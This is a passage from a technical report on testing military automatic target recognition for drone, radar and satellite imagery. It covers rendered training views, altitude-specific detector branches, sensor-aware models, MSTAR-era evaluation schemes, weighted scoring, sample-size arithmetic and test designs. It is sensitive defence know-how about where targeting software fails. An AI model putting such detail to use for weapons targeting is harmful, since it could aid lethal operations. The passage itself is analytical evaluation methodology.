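Training on rendered views raised the score at 50 metres by almost 0.3. The maximum score is 1, so the detector trained only on real images had lost at most 0.47 at that distance, and at least three fifths of its loss came from mismatch. A larger version of the detector lost less, scoring 0.672 at 50 metres after training on real images and 0.899 after training on rendered ones.

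The trial does not show how much of the gain came from the new angles. Moving from 15 to 50 metres also makes people look smaller, which shrinking the original images would imitate, but Maxey and colleagues did not train a detector on shrunken images. The renderer and the tests also appear to have used the same field and the same group of people, so a unit would need overlapping photographs of the actual target, or of one like it, before it could render anything.

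They also ran the experiment in reverse, from 50 metres down to 15. The score rose from 0.537 to 0.713, still well below the scores at 35 to 45 metres in the table, even though people appear larger and clearer from 15 metres. A renderer given only distant photographs cannot supply the detail visible up close.

Moving targets are harder to render because they are in a different place in each photograph. Maxey and colleagues extended an existing method for rendering scenes that change over time and tested it on video of people in a baseball stadium. Adding rendered images raised the smaller detector's score from 0.234 to 0.263 but did not change the larger detector's score. They had kept the rendered cameras close to the real flight path to avoid errors, so the new images added little variety.

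In *Novel view synthesis with compressed sensing as data augmentation for SAR ATR*, Banas, Hill and colleagues generated radar images of vehicles at new azimuths. They simulated 50 images of each of the ten MSTAR vehicles, in ten clusters of azimuths around the circle, and combined the underlying echoes. An algorithm then searched for a picture of each vehicle that used few bright points but still explained those echoes. From these pictures they calculated an image of each vehicle at every degree of azimuth, 3,600 in all.

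Banas and colleagues tested a small network on the 3,203 real MSTAR images at a depression angle of 15 degrees. Trained on the 500 original simulated images, it classified 47.7 percent correctly. Adding the new views raised this to 55.6 percent, and training on the new views first and the originals afterwards gave 57.3 percent. These scores are far below the 99 percent of the standard test because the network saw no real radar images in training, so they reflect both the missing azimuths and the difference between simulated and real images. Banas and colleagues had simulated every vehicle through the full circle of azimuths, but they did not report results for a network trained on all of those images, which would have shown how much complete coverage improves accuracy.

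The algorithm cannot add reflectors that are not visible in the original images. In Banas and colleagues' T-62 example, the new views lacked bright points that appeared in a full simulation. If a flat panel faces the radar only in a gap between clusters, its flash is missing from the training set. They suggest using the left-right symmetry of vehicles to fill some of these gaps, which would fit the ATRNet-STAR result that mirror-image views were the easiest.

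### Height and angle from the drone's own instruments

A drone measures its height and camera angle in flight, and the simplest use of these measurements is to resize each image to the GSD on which the model trained. Resizing also lets researchers train a model on images from another sensor. *Transfer Learning for Onboard Cloud Segmentation in Thermal Earth Observation* (2025) describes a search for labelled images from an older satellite to train a model for FOREST-2, a small thermal satellite with a GSD of 200 metres. The researchers chose Landsat-7, whose thermal band responds to nearly the same wavelengths, and resampled its 60-metre images to 200 metres. They changed nothing else, since the match in wavelength removed the other main difference between the sensors.

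Besides the angle branches described in the last section, Kiefer and colleagues built branches for height and time of day. They trained a detector on all their drone images, then froze its early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges, and copied the later layers once for each condition. They trained each copy further on images from its condition only. Only the matching copy runs in flight, so detection takes no longer than before. The extra training added 6 to 13 percent to the training time.

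The table shows Kiefer and colleagues' results on VisDrone, given as mAP in percent at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Their detector for this dataset has five stages before it classifies objects. They estimated the height bands by looking at the images.

| Height | One detector | Separate detector per height | First four stages shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, up to 30 m | 49.1 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| Medium, 30–80 m | 49.7 | 49.6 | 50.2 |
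| High, 80–100 m | 36.0 | 35.5 | 37.5 |
| All | 48.6 | 48.3 | 49.9 |

Sharing most of the network worked better than training a separate detector for each height band, probably because the high band has too few images to train a whole detector. Branches for camera angle raised the overall score by 0.8 points, and branches for day and night raised it by 0.4. Branches for height, angle and time combined helped most in rare conditions. For example, the score rose from 51.6 to 56.5 on medium-height, slanted night images, which contain about 4 percent of the labelled objects. But the overall score was 49.6, slightly lower than with branches for height alone.

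On UAVDT, height branches raised the low-altitude score from 61.9 to 62.5 and the medium-altitude score from 58.1 to 60.5. The high-altitude score stayed at 24.1 because only about 1 percent of the training images came from that height. A branch needs training images from its height, so the method does not help a drone that flies higher than any in its training set. The overall score also stayed at 49.4. Average precision ranks all detections together by confidence, so one possible reason is that the branches' confidence scores were not comparable.

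The same branches raised the score of a small, fast detector, EfficientDet-D0, from 17.1 to 38.1 on UAVDT. Kiefer and colleagues credit the branches with correcting the imbalance between heights. The larger detector gained nothing overall on the same images, so most of the 21-point gain probably reflects the small detector's low starting score.

The most precise test by Kiefer and colleagues used PeopleOnGrass, their own collection of 2,900 images taken between 4 and 103 metres up, with the height and angle recorded for each. EfficientDet-D0 scored 82.0 with one branch, 86.2 with three and 87.9 with six. Narrower bands raised the score but make the system more sensitive to measurement error. If the altimeter always reads 5 metres too high and the drone spends equal time at every height, the software picks the wrong branch about 10 percent of the time with three bands and 25 percent with six.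 Using a neighbouring branch may do little harm, because images from the two bands look alike near their border. Kiefer and colleagues acknowledge that their recorded values contain sensor errors but did not test the effect.

Hills could cause larger errors. A barometer measures height above the take-off point, so a drone that reads 100 metres over a hill 30 metres high is 70 metres above the ground. Software that resizes the drone's images as if they were taken from 100 metres makes every vehicle 43 percent too long. The original images might not have had this mismatch. A laser rangefinder or terrain map would remove most of this error.

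### Models that take wavelength or resolution as input

*The View From Space* (2025) reports that large models for satellite images were often trained on a single kind of optical image. Newer models take a description of the sensor as input along with the image. DOFA takes the wavelength of each band, Panopticon takes the wavelength or, for radar, the polarisation, and Scale-MAE takes the ground sample distance (GSD). In principle, such a model can process images from a camera built after the model was trained.

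Many reported successes with unseen sensors do not show that a unit could use a model on a new sensor without retraining it. In these tests, researchers normally pre-train the model without the new sensor but then train its final layers on labelled images from it. A good score means that the model needs less retraining, which is still useful. *RAMEN* (2025) presents a model with adjustable resolution that had the best average score on three tasks whose sensors were absent from its pre-training, including one with 30-metre pixels and another with 3-metre pixels. *SkySense V2* (2025) scored 66.8 percent on land-cover images from Gaofen-2, a satellite absent from its pre-training data, against 65.3 for its predecessor. *Any-Optical-Model* (2025) was pre-trained on about 1.56 million images with resolutions from 0.1 to 100 metres and was also tested on several satellites.

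*GeoCrossBench* withholds the new bands from both stages. It fine-tuned 13 models on some Sentinel-2 bands and tested them on others without further training. DOFA had the best average score when the bands matched (61.3), and Panopticon had the best when none of the test bands had appeared in fine-tuning (22.75). When the test images kept the training bands and added new ones, the best model was an ordinary network pre-trained on everyday photographs, which scored 56.2 and receives no wavelength information. It also had the best average over all three settings.

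The 38-point drop between the first two figures overstates the effect of the mismatch, because some of the tests move from colour images to radar and the benchmark includes no models trained on radar alone to show how well they could do there. The move to radar is also the benchmark's only real change of satellite. The other tests simulate a new satellite by withholding Sentinel-2 bands, so they leave out any difference in noise, sharpness or pixel size.

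In the radar ship study, which tested transfer between real satellites, DOFA beat chance in only one direction. Scale-MAE, which was designed to handle changes in resolution but pretrained only on optical images, did not beat chance in either direction.

Published tests that deliberately give these models a wrong wavelength or GSD are hard to find, though they would be easy to run. The nearest case is Φsat-2, where an incorrect conversion of pixel values disrupted software that had worked in simulation. There is also little evidence on vehicles. The *GeoCrossBench* tasks include mapping floods, crops and buildings from images with pixels of 10 metres or more, in which a tank would not fill one pixel.

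## Operating conditions and how performance is reported

When a drone logs its height, camera angle and sensor with every image, testers can score a recogniser separately for each height, angle and sensor instead of once over all images. Air Force evaluators adopted this way of reporting in the 1990s for the MSTAR programme, whose software had to recognise vehicles in views that nobody had measured.

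### How Air Force evaluators sorted the conditions

Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1995), in *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)*, divided everything that shapes an image into three groups. Class factors, such as the vehicle's type and heading, are what the software tries to determine. Known factors, such as the depression angle, also change the image, but the system has their values while it operates. Noise factors, such as dents in the armour or electronic noise, are unknown, and nobody tries to determine them.

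The crew normally knows when the height, lens or radar band has changed. In flight, they can therefore use a table of scores by height and angle to look up the score for their current conditions. They can't do that with a table of scores by type of camouflage.

Later Air Force papers sorted operating conditions by source. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, listed them for the public MSTAR images under target (type, version, turret position), sensing (depression angle, added noise) and environment (the place and date of the collection). Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon (2007), in *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment*, added the algorithm's training as a fourth category. Training matters when the sensor changes, because a steep view that one recogniser handles easily can cause another to fail if it was not trained on such views.

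The evaluators also distinguished between the conditions a system was trained on, those in the test and those it would meet in use. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997), in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, proposed four measures of performance: accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility. What a test measures depends on how its images relate to the training images and to the conditions the software can model. Suppose a system is trained on measured images at a depression angle of 17 degrees and uses a computer model to predict images at other angles. A test at 17 degrees would measure accuracy, and a test at 30 degrees would measure extensibility, which is how far the model extends the system beyond its measured images. A test on targets under a camouflage net that the model leaves out would measure robustness. Utility depends on the mixture of conditions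 in actual operations.

Ross and Mossing (1999) reported in *MSTAR evaluation methodology* that three years of regular independent evaluations had clarified how to choose test conditions and why evaluators should be independent of developers. Pierson and Ross (2000) wrote in *Automatic target recognition (ATR) evaluation theory* that evaluating a recogniser had become as important as designing it.

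The public images cover only a small part of this scheme. Wise and colleagues tabulate 17,096 target images of 23 individual objects against 15 combinations of collection, scene and depression angle, and only 67 of the 345 cells contain any images. All the images came from one X-band radar, so the sensor conditions vary in little besides depression angle.

The ten ready-made test missions in AdaptSAPS are narrower still. They leave out every depression angle above 17 degrees and vary mainly the vehicles and the clutter. Wise and colleagues also assumed that images collected in Alabama in September 1995 did not differ significantly from those collected in Florida in November 1996. Later results make that assumption doubtful, since a change of scene lowered accuracy on ATRNet-STAR by more than 70 points.

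AdaptSAPS did improve on most later benchmarks by scoring confidence as well as recognition:

score = (E + 1 − D) / 2

D measures how well the software's reported probabilities separate images with targets from images without. To get E, the program sorts the answers into five equal groups by reported probability, compares each group's average probability with the share that were targets, and combines the five differences. A lower score is better. A group with a reported probability of 0.90 and a true share of 0.25, the figures in Simpson's missile test, would contribute a difference of 0.65.

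### What one average hides

The ConvNeXt classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on radar images at 15 degrees scored 63.2 percent at 30 degrees, 45.1 at 45 and 21.3 at 60. The plain average is 43 percent. On a mission flown 80 percent at 30 degrees and 10 percent at each of the other angles, the classifier would get 57 percent right:

0.8 × 63.2 + 0.1 × 45.1 + 0.1 × 21.3 = 57.2

If the aircraft spent 80 percent of the mission at 60 degrees and 10 percent at each of the others, the result would be 28 percent. Anyone with the three separate scores can calculate the figure for their own mission, but nobody can recover those scores from the 43 percent figure.

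The weighting is exact for accuracy but only approximate for mAP, because a detector that is systematically more confident in one condition can have a low combined mAP even when its mAP in each condition is high.

Kiefer and colleagues proposed a domain-averaged score, which gives every condition the same weight however many images it has:

average mAP = (mAP in condition 1 + … + mAP in condition D) / D

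A hypothetical detector with an mAP of 1 in one condition and 0.1 in another has a domain-averaged mAP of 0.55 whatever the proportion of images from each, whereas its ordinary mAP can stay above 0.8. On the UAVDT traffic videos, using separate branches for each height raised the domain-averaged score from 48.0 to 49.0, while the ordinary score stayed at 49.4. The gain came from images taken at low and medium height, and the rare high-altitude images contributed nothing to it.

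Equal weighting also has a weakness, because the average depends on how the evaluator divides the images. The scores that Kiefer and colleagues report for one unchanged detector on VisDrone show this.

| Division of the VisDrone images | Groups | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 48.6 |
| Overhead or slanted | 2 | 43.5 |
| Low, medium or high | 3 | 44.9 |
| Day or night | 2 | 50.2 |
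| Height and angle | 6 | 50.5 |
| Height, angle and time of day | 8 | 50.9 |

Splitting the images by both height and angle gives an average score more than 5 points higher than splitting by height alone. The main reason is the group of overhead images from low altitude, on which the detector scored 84.6. That group must be small, because low-altitude images as a whole scored 49.1, the same as the slanted ones among them, but it still has a weight of one sixth in the average.

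Kiefer and colleagues argue for weighting conditions equally as a starting point and leave other weightings to the user. Equal weights suit a comparison of models for a drone whose missions nobody can predict. They also suit a test in which the evaluator has already set the mixture of conditions, which is why Wise and colleagues used a plain average within each AdaptSAPS mission. Equal weights are wrong for a patrol aircraft that always flies at one height. Kahler and colleagues wanted to estimate how often each condition occurs in the real world, and such an estimate would supply the weights. If failure in any one condition is unacceptable, the lowest score should be reported instead of an average.

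### How many images a full table needs

Suppose an air force wants to test 3 sensors, 3 heights, 4 angles and 2 levels of compression. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 combinations, or cells. The number of images each cell needs depends on the margin of error:

images = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the true accuracy, and 1.96 is the factor for 95 percent confidence. The required sample is largest at p = 0.5, where a margin of 5 percentage points requires 385 images per cell, or 27,720 for all 72 cells.

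That total is enough only if the 385 images in each cell are independent, but 385 consecutive video frames cover 13 seconds and may show one convoy from one direction. The margin also applies to one cell at a time. The difference between two cells has a margin of about 7 points, so the air force could not reliably detect a loss of 5 points between two heights. If it wants a separate figure for each of ten vehicle types, it needs 277,200 images.

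Separating information loss from mismatch takes still more work. The same test images can be used for every model, but each new condition requires collecting and labeling training images and training a model on them.

### Testing fewer combinations

The smallest test plan starts from a baseline and changes one condition at a time. In the example it needs 9 cells: the baseline, 2 other sensors, 2 other heights, 3 other angles and 1 other level of compression. *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, Higdon's 2001 thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, reports that Timothy Ross, who sponsored the thesis, described this approach as common practice in 2000.

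The plan misses conditions whose combined effect is worse than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a recogniser might score 90 percent at the baseline, 80 percent from a greater height and 85 percent with heavy compression. Adding the two losses predicts 75 percent when the drone flies higher and also compresses heavily. But objects look smaller from a greater height, and compression removes small objects first, so the true figure could be 50 percent. In the field, conditions usually change together, as they did in Simpson's case.

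Combinatorial testing covers every pair of settings at least once. In the example, 12 cells are enough, because the 4 angles and 3 sensors make 12 pairs and the same cells can also cover every pair that involves a height or compression level.

| Depression angle | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | Low, light compression | Medium, heavy | High, light |
| 60° | Medium, heavy | High, light | Low, heavy |
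| 45° | High, light | Low, heavy | Medium, heavy |
| 30° | Low, light | Medium, light | High, heavy |

With 385 images in each cell, the plan requires 4,620 images, a sixth of the full table. If one sensor fails at one height, at least one cell will show it. The plan can still miss a failure that occurs only when three settings combine, such as sensor B flying high with heavy compression, and a single bad cell doesn't show which of its settings caused the failure.

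Higdon recommended fractional factorial designs, which aim to estimate the effect of each condition as well as find failures. With seven conditions at two levels each, a full test has 128 cells, and he proposed running 16. He wrote that these would still give the effects of all seven conditions and of every pair, but 16 cells are too few to estimate every pair's effect. Seven conditions form 21 pairs, and 16 results can support at most 16 separate estimates, one of which is the overall average. A well-chosen set of 16 separates the seven single effects from the pair effects but leaves the pair effects mixed with one another, so the tester would need more cells to separate any that looked important.

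He therefore combined the designs with sequential testing. The tester screens many conditions with a small design, drops those that make no difference, studies the rest in detail and saves the last flights for conditions with inconsistent results. Image counts can be set the same way. Suppose the air force requires 70 percent accuracy and starts with 100 images in each of the 72 cells. A cell that scores above 80 or below 60 percent is probably settled. If 60 cells are settled and the other 12 get 285 more images each, the total is 10,620 images, compared with 27,720 if every cell got 385. Looking at the results twice somewhat raises the risk of a wrong verdict, so the tester should set the stopping rule before the first flight.

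Stephens, Ross and colleagues (2024) applied a related approach to radar in *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance*. They found that informed sampling of test conditions measured the gap between training and test angles more efficiently than uninformed sampling as the gap narrowed.

### Fitted performance curves

A table treats 60 and 70 metres as unrelated cells, although a recogniser's score at one says a good deal about the other. Fitting a curve uses that connection. Higdon suggested logistic regression, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1:

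probability = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …) / (1 + e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a condition, such as height, and the software estimates each b from the test results. The effects of the conditions multiply the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A recogniser that is right 90 percent of the time has odds of 9. If doubling the height halves the odds to 4.5, its accuracy drops to 82 percent. If heavy compression halves them again to 2.25, accuracy drops to 69 percent. An extra term can represent conditions that do more harm together than their separate effects predict.

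Fitting a curve also gives testers a reason to record details. Higdon observed that evaluators often noted only the target type, its state and the general surroundings. When a factor isn't recorded, the analysis counts its effect on the scores as random error. Recording the exact angle or the number of pixels on target takes little effort and reduces the uncertainty in the other estimates.

Higdon had no new flight data, so he tested his advice on simulated results. A full factorial design reduced the error in estimated performance the most, and logistic regression helped mainly when two conditions interacted strongly. Because he generated the results from a logistic formula, the test favoured logistic regression.

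Real recognisers can also lose accuracy more abruptly than a smooth curve predicts. In the satellite study by Shermeyer and Van Etten, the score for small aircraft held up as pixel size increased to 1.2 metres, then collapsed at 2.4 metres. A curve fitted only to the finer resolutions would have missed the collapse. Testers should therefore include some test cells near the expected limit, which they can estimate from the number of pixels on target, and should not extend the curve beyond the conditions they tested.

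Radar researchers call such a fitted formula a performance model. In *ATR performance modeling concepts*, Ross, Baker and colleagues (2016) explain that a recogniser turns sensor data into decisions, while a performance model turns operating conditions into the probabilities of those decisions. They add that people have built many such models, but one rarely fits a particular need. *Classifier models for SAR ATR performance prediction* (2024) still describes performance as a function of target, environment and sensor conditions, much as evaluators did in the 1990s.

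### Simulated cameras as a test tool

Software can fill some cells without a flight. Kitware's open-source *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)* alters existing labelled images to simulate a different camera, for example one with a different focal length or aperture. An engineer can shorten the simulated focal length step by step, run the recogniser on each altered set and see where its score starts to drop. The labels carry over from the original images.

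Kitware, a US software company, develops the toolkit for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the programme aims to make shared test software available across the Defense Department. Kitware's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* argues that exhaustive test data are too expensive to collect and that common image-editing libraries ignore the physics of particular sensors.

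Some of the toolkit's camera effects come from pyBSM, the aerial camera simulator. Jaffe and colleagues report that pyBSM derives from the older ERIM Image Based Sensor Model, and that its developers, LeMaster and colleagues, demonstrated it by altering pictures and measuring how well a face detector still worked.

Kitware's *NAML 2026*, a conference notice, describes the intended user as a test engineer who must check a developer's claims without seeing the model or its training data. This engineer can measure the total drop in performance but cannot determine its causes. If the score falls from 80 to 50 when the simulated focal length halves, only the developer can find out how much of that drop retraining on the altered images would recover. A test contract could require the developer to retrain the model this way and report the new score.

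The simulation is also limited by its source images, so simulating these lens effects can't fill the cells for a sharper camera or a new viewing angle.

Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (2026) states that the toolkit should show users where they need deeper evaluation and is not meant to replace operational testing. The page lists two conference studies from March 2026. One simulated water drops on the lens, the problem that Manson reported from drone boats, and used images that are not public. The other applied pyBSM effects to overhead images, some public and some not. Neither entry mentions flying the simulated camera and comparing its real scores with the predicted ones, and published results of such a check are hard to find.

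The closest evidence comes from satellites and is mixed. Detectors for storage tanks scored almost as well on real SPOT images as on aerial images of the same pixel size. But software that separated algae from sediment in simulated Φsat-2 images mislabelled large areas of normal sea in the real ones. A check on an aircraft can be small. With 385 simulated and 385 real images from the same camera settings, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores would be 7 points. If the predicted score were 70 percent and the measured score 58, the tester would know that the simulation was missing something.

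### What official guidance asks for

Higdon found that the Air Force's test instructions of the 1990s prescribed the scientific method but did not specify how to choose test conditions. A working group on target recognition had already recommended factorial designs in 1990, but this had little effect on practice.

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 promised an alliance-wide landscape for testing and validating AI. The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024, and the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in December. The British and American documents treat testing as work that continues after a system enters service, which suits software that a unit may retrain or move to a new aircraft. All three documents cover AI in general and leave the choice of sensors, heights and angles to each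 programme's test plan. A programme could test under realistic conditions and still report only an average score across all of them.

### The case against a full table

The most obvious objection to a full table is its cost. At half a minute per vehicle and one vehicle per image, labelling 27,720 images takes about 230 hours, which a defence ministry can afford. The flights cost more, because each cell needs vehicles in many places and headings. Some targets, such as a foreign missile launcher, may not be available. A full table isn't feasible for these, and the practical choice is to combine simulated cells with a few real ones.

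Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because a table showing that accuracy falls to 21 percent at 60 degrees would help an enemy decide which drones to worry about. This is a good reason to classify the scores, but they should still be measured, and the crew that flies the drone needs them most. A ministry could also publish which conditions it tested and how many images it used, without the results.

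A detailed table can mislead when some cells contain few images. A cell with 20 images has a margin of error of about 22 points. Even with 385 images in every cell, about 4 of the table's 72 true values would lie outside their margins by chance, and a reader looking for the worst cell will often find one of those. MSTAR's empty cells and VisDrone's few high, overhead night images show that sparsely filled cells are normal in collections not designed as tests.

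Cells with few images are a reason to report the number of images and the margin of error beside each score, and to merge neighbouring cells or fit a curve where the numbers are too small. But merged cells must have similar physical conditions. The classifier scored 63 percent at 30 degrees of depression and 21 percent at 60, so combining the two would have given an average of 42 percent, which is not accurate for either angle.
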